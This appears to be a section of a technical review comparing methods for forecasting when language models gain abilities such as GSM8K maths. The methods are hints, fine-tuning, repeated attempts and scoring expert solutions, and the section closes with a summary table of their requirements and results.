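Helping a failing model is useful for forecasting only if the resulting scores show how close it is to succeeding. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried giving the model the correct answer with probability $H$ and otherwise letting it answer unaided. If its unaided accuracy is $a$, its accuracy with this help is $H + (1 - H)a$. Every model with $a = 0$ therefore scores $H$, whether or not it is close to succeeding. Fine-tuning does separate failing models, since stronger checkpoints score higher than weaker ones after training on the same data.

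### The hinted forecast on GSM8K

Van Adrichem and colleagues used three kinds of hint. Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. The third kind, logit mixing, brings in a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. Logit mixing adds the two models' scores for each candidate $j$:

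$$s_j = z_j^{\text{model}} + H\,z_j^{\text{teacher}}$$

For example, suppose that a solution requires ten choices between a right and a wrong token. The teacher's logit is 3 higher for the right token. A weak model's logit is 2 higher for the wrong token, and a slightly better model's is 1 higher. Without hints, the two weaker models pick the right token 12% and 27% of the time, so both almost never get all ten right. At $H = 1$ they pick it 73% and 88% of the time and complete the solution in about 4% and 28% of attempts, so their scores now differ clearly.

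The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with the same recipe, using between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOPs. Without hints, every Delphi model below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scores between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, and the largest model scores 25.9%. A law fitted to the hinted scores of models with at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. A standard law, fitted to the same models' unhinted scores, gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models of up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs to the standard law's fit only reduced its error to 12 points.

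They repeated the hinted forecast with nine cut-offs for the strongest model used. The worst error was 6.6 points, when the strongest model had 0.03% of the target's compute. But all nine forecasts are of the same model, which its developers trained only once, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work on other targets.

Logit mixing also requires a reference solution for each test problem and a teacher that shares the evaluated model's tokenizer, because the method adds the logits token by token. Delphi had a suitable teacher in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which received the solution as a hint in its prompt. For other model families, the researchers had to use a larger member of the same family. These teachers tended to write unnatural solutions that mentioned the hint, and the forecasts were poor. Accurate forecasts also required several training seeds.

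Truncation and masking don't need a teacher, but they help only as far as the model can use the text it is given. Even when given the whole solution except the final answer, Delphi models below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored at most 12%. Beyond a tenfold gap in compute, masking gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation gave ones that were much too high, so the researchers averaged the two. The average beat the standard law in 17 of 19 comparisons, which also covered chat models on AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). In one comparison, the standard law was fitted to only two small Qwen2.5 models and predicted nearly 100% on AIME for the 32B version, which scores about 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

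### Comparing hints with fine-tuning

No published study seems to have run both methods on the same models. Van Adrichem and colleagues discuss fine-tuning as a case of their general recipe but did not test it.

The published results are hard to compare because hints are used to predict a given model's accuracy, while fine-tuning is used to predict the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. An error of 3 percentage points in accuracy has no fixed equivalent in nats of loss. The hinted law does imply that accuracy starts to rise at the compute where the sigmoid leaves the floor, but the researchers scored only its accuracy forecasts.

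The gaps in compute are not quite comparable either. The hinted forecast spanned a factor of 1,000, compared with about four at best for fine-tuning, but its target at $10^{23}$ FLOPs was well past emergence. Delphi's accuracy rises above its floor at around $10^{22}$ FLOPs, so the lead would be closer to a factor of 100 by the measure that Snell and colleagues used. That is still far longer than the lead from fine-tuning, though a forecast of the target's accuracy can be good even if it is somewhat wrong about where emergence begins.

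The hinted forecasts also used several seeds, while the fine-tuning forecasts came from a single 3B run. The fairer comparison is probably with the hinted method's mean error with one seed, which was 10.2 points, rather than 3.3 with several. For a true accuracy of 25.9%, an error of 10.2 points would mean a forecast of about 16% or 36%.

Compute is a weak argument against fine-tuning, even though GSM8K alone took 104 runs. At roughly 300 tokens per problem, one pass through the full training set with the 3B model takes about $4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. Most runs used only a fraction of the set, so one pass for every run would total about $10^{18}$ FLOPs. Van Adrichem and colleagues pretrained three new models at $5.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs each, or about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ in total. Even if each fine-tuning run made several passes, that is dozens of times as much compute. Fine-tuning forecasts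 might also improve with extra seeds, in which case they would need the same additional compute.

The two methods differ more in the data they need. Fine-tuning needs hundreds of training examples and a separate set of test questions, while hints need only the test questions and their solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues used 256 problems for GSM8K and 60 for AIME. If experts have to write every example by hand, 60 solved problems take much less work than several hundred.

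Fine-tuning is better suited than hints to tasks with one-word answers, such as CoLA or multiple-choice questions. If the solution is just the letter B, masking reveals the whole answer with probability $H$, which is the useless kind of help described above. Someone would have to write an explanation for each question before hints could work.

The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run, because Delphi's weights are public. Researchers could fine-tune the models trained with up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs on varying amounts of GSM8K training data, forecast where few-shot accuracy starts to rise above its floor, and compare that forecast with the starting point that the hinted law implies.

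### Repeated attempts

A model that fails a problem on its first attempt may solve it once in 10,000. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let models keep trying until they succeeded once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts per problem. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate, which followed

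$$\text{success rate} = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, $c$ was 3.54 and $\alpha$ was 0.29 with $N$ in billions. The formula gives a success rate of about 0.006% for a model with 30 million parameters, far too low for an ordinary test to detect, and about 6.4% for one with 2.4 billion.

They forecast the 2.4B model from models of up to 1.5B. Their best version fitted a separate curve to each problem and predicted 5.987%, against a true value of 5.990%. On another task, naming films from emoji, the error was 19% of the true value, so the closeness of the first match was partly luck. The forecast also covered only a small increase in scale. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the 2.4B model took about 2.6 times as much compute as the 1.5B model.

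Forecasts can span longer gaps in compute on GSM8K. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) forecast the success rate of Pythia 12B from smaller Pythia models and earlier checkpoints. Forecasts based on compute were reliable when the strongest model used was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, the factor fell to about 30.

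Forecasting from repeated attempts doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses will soon pick the right letter. It can also mislead when improvement speeds up with scale. Hu and colleagues found such acceleration, which they consider hard to predict, on five of eight tasks that required following unusual patterns in the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues treated the number of attempts as a kind of hint. This approach generally beat the standard law but did worse than the average of truncation and masking.

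The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval that OpenAI registered before training ended, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted its scaling law only to problems that every model had solved at least once. The smaller models therefore already had success rates above zero, so this was a forecast over a large increase in compute for a task like test A from the first section.

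Any law fitted to very small models also depends on how well their developers tuned them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tried many training settings at each model size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The estimated scaling law was unreliable with 16 settings per size and became accurate only with 256. This matters most for Hu and colleagues, whose smallest model had 30 million parameters. Using checkpoints from one larger run, as in the fine-tuning study, avoids comparing model sizes that were tuned unequally well.

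### Scoring models on existing solutions

A forecaster can also skip generation and measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert-written solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) combined measures such as how often the expert's token was the model's top choice. This let them extrapolate accuracy across an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of existing alternatives.

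Such a measure improves smoothly even while accuracy is at the floor, but the forecaster still has to convert it into accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi in two steps, predicting the loss on GSM8K solutions from compute and then accuracy from that loss. When they fitted the second step only to the small models, whose accuracies were near zero, it predicted almost no improvement and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding stronger models from other families, which a developer at the frontier would not have, fixed the second step, but small errors in the predicted loss then caused large errors in the predicted accuracy.

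*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) gives base models a head start on software agent tasks. It takes a stronger agent's successful attempt, finds the first edit after which the project's tests pass, and has a base model try to finish from just before that edit. Without the head start, base models nearly always fail because they can't operate the tools. When ten base models were given the head start and 16 attempts each, their ranking closely matched that of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The paper ranks existing models and does not forecast larger ones, but the head start works much like a truncation hint, so a hinted law for agents seems feasible if at least one successful attempt is available to supply the hint.

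*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when an ability will emerge within a single training run. It uses an attention pattern that forms in small two-layer models before they learn to copy repeated text, with a median lead of about 15% of training.

For tasks with worked solutions, hints now seem better to try first, mainly because they have allowed forecasts further ahead and need fewer examples. Fine-tuning is still worth doing for tasks with one-word answers, and when an evaluator also wants to know what today's models could do after training.

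| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Hundreds to thousands of training examples, and checkpoints with known loss | Loss at which few-shot accuracy starts to rise | Within 0.1 nats on four tasks, up to about 4 times the compute ahead |
| Hints with a teacher (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions, a stronger teacher with the same tokenizer, several seeds | Accuracy of a larger model | Within 3 points on GSM8K across 1,000 times the compute, for one target |
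| Hints without a teacher (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions | Accuracy of a larger model | Better than a standard law in 17 of 19 comparisons |
| Repeated attempts (Hu and colleagues) | Answers that a program can check and a guesser can't hit, and up to 100,000 attempts per problem | Accuracy of a larger model | Errors of 0.05% to 19% of the true value, about 2.6 times the compute ahead |
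| OpenAI's forecast (*GPT-4 Technical Report*) | Smaller models that sometimes solve every problem used | Success rate on part of HumanEval | An accurate forecast across 1,000 times the compute |
| Scoring expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Expert solutions and the model's token probabilities | Accuracy later in training, or the order of models | About half the error of alternatives across 18 times the compute |
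| Finishing an agent's attempt (Yu and colleagues) | A successful attempt by a stronger agent, and tests | Order of base models after post-training | Rank correlation of 0.988 across ten models |
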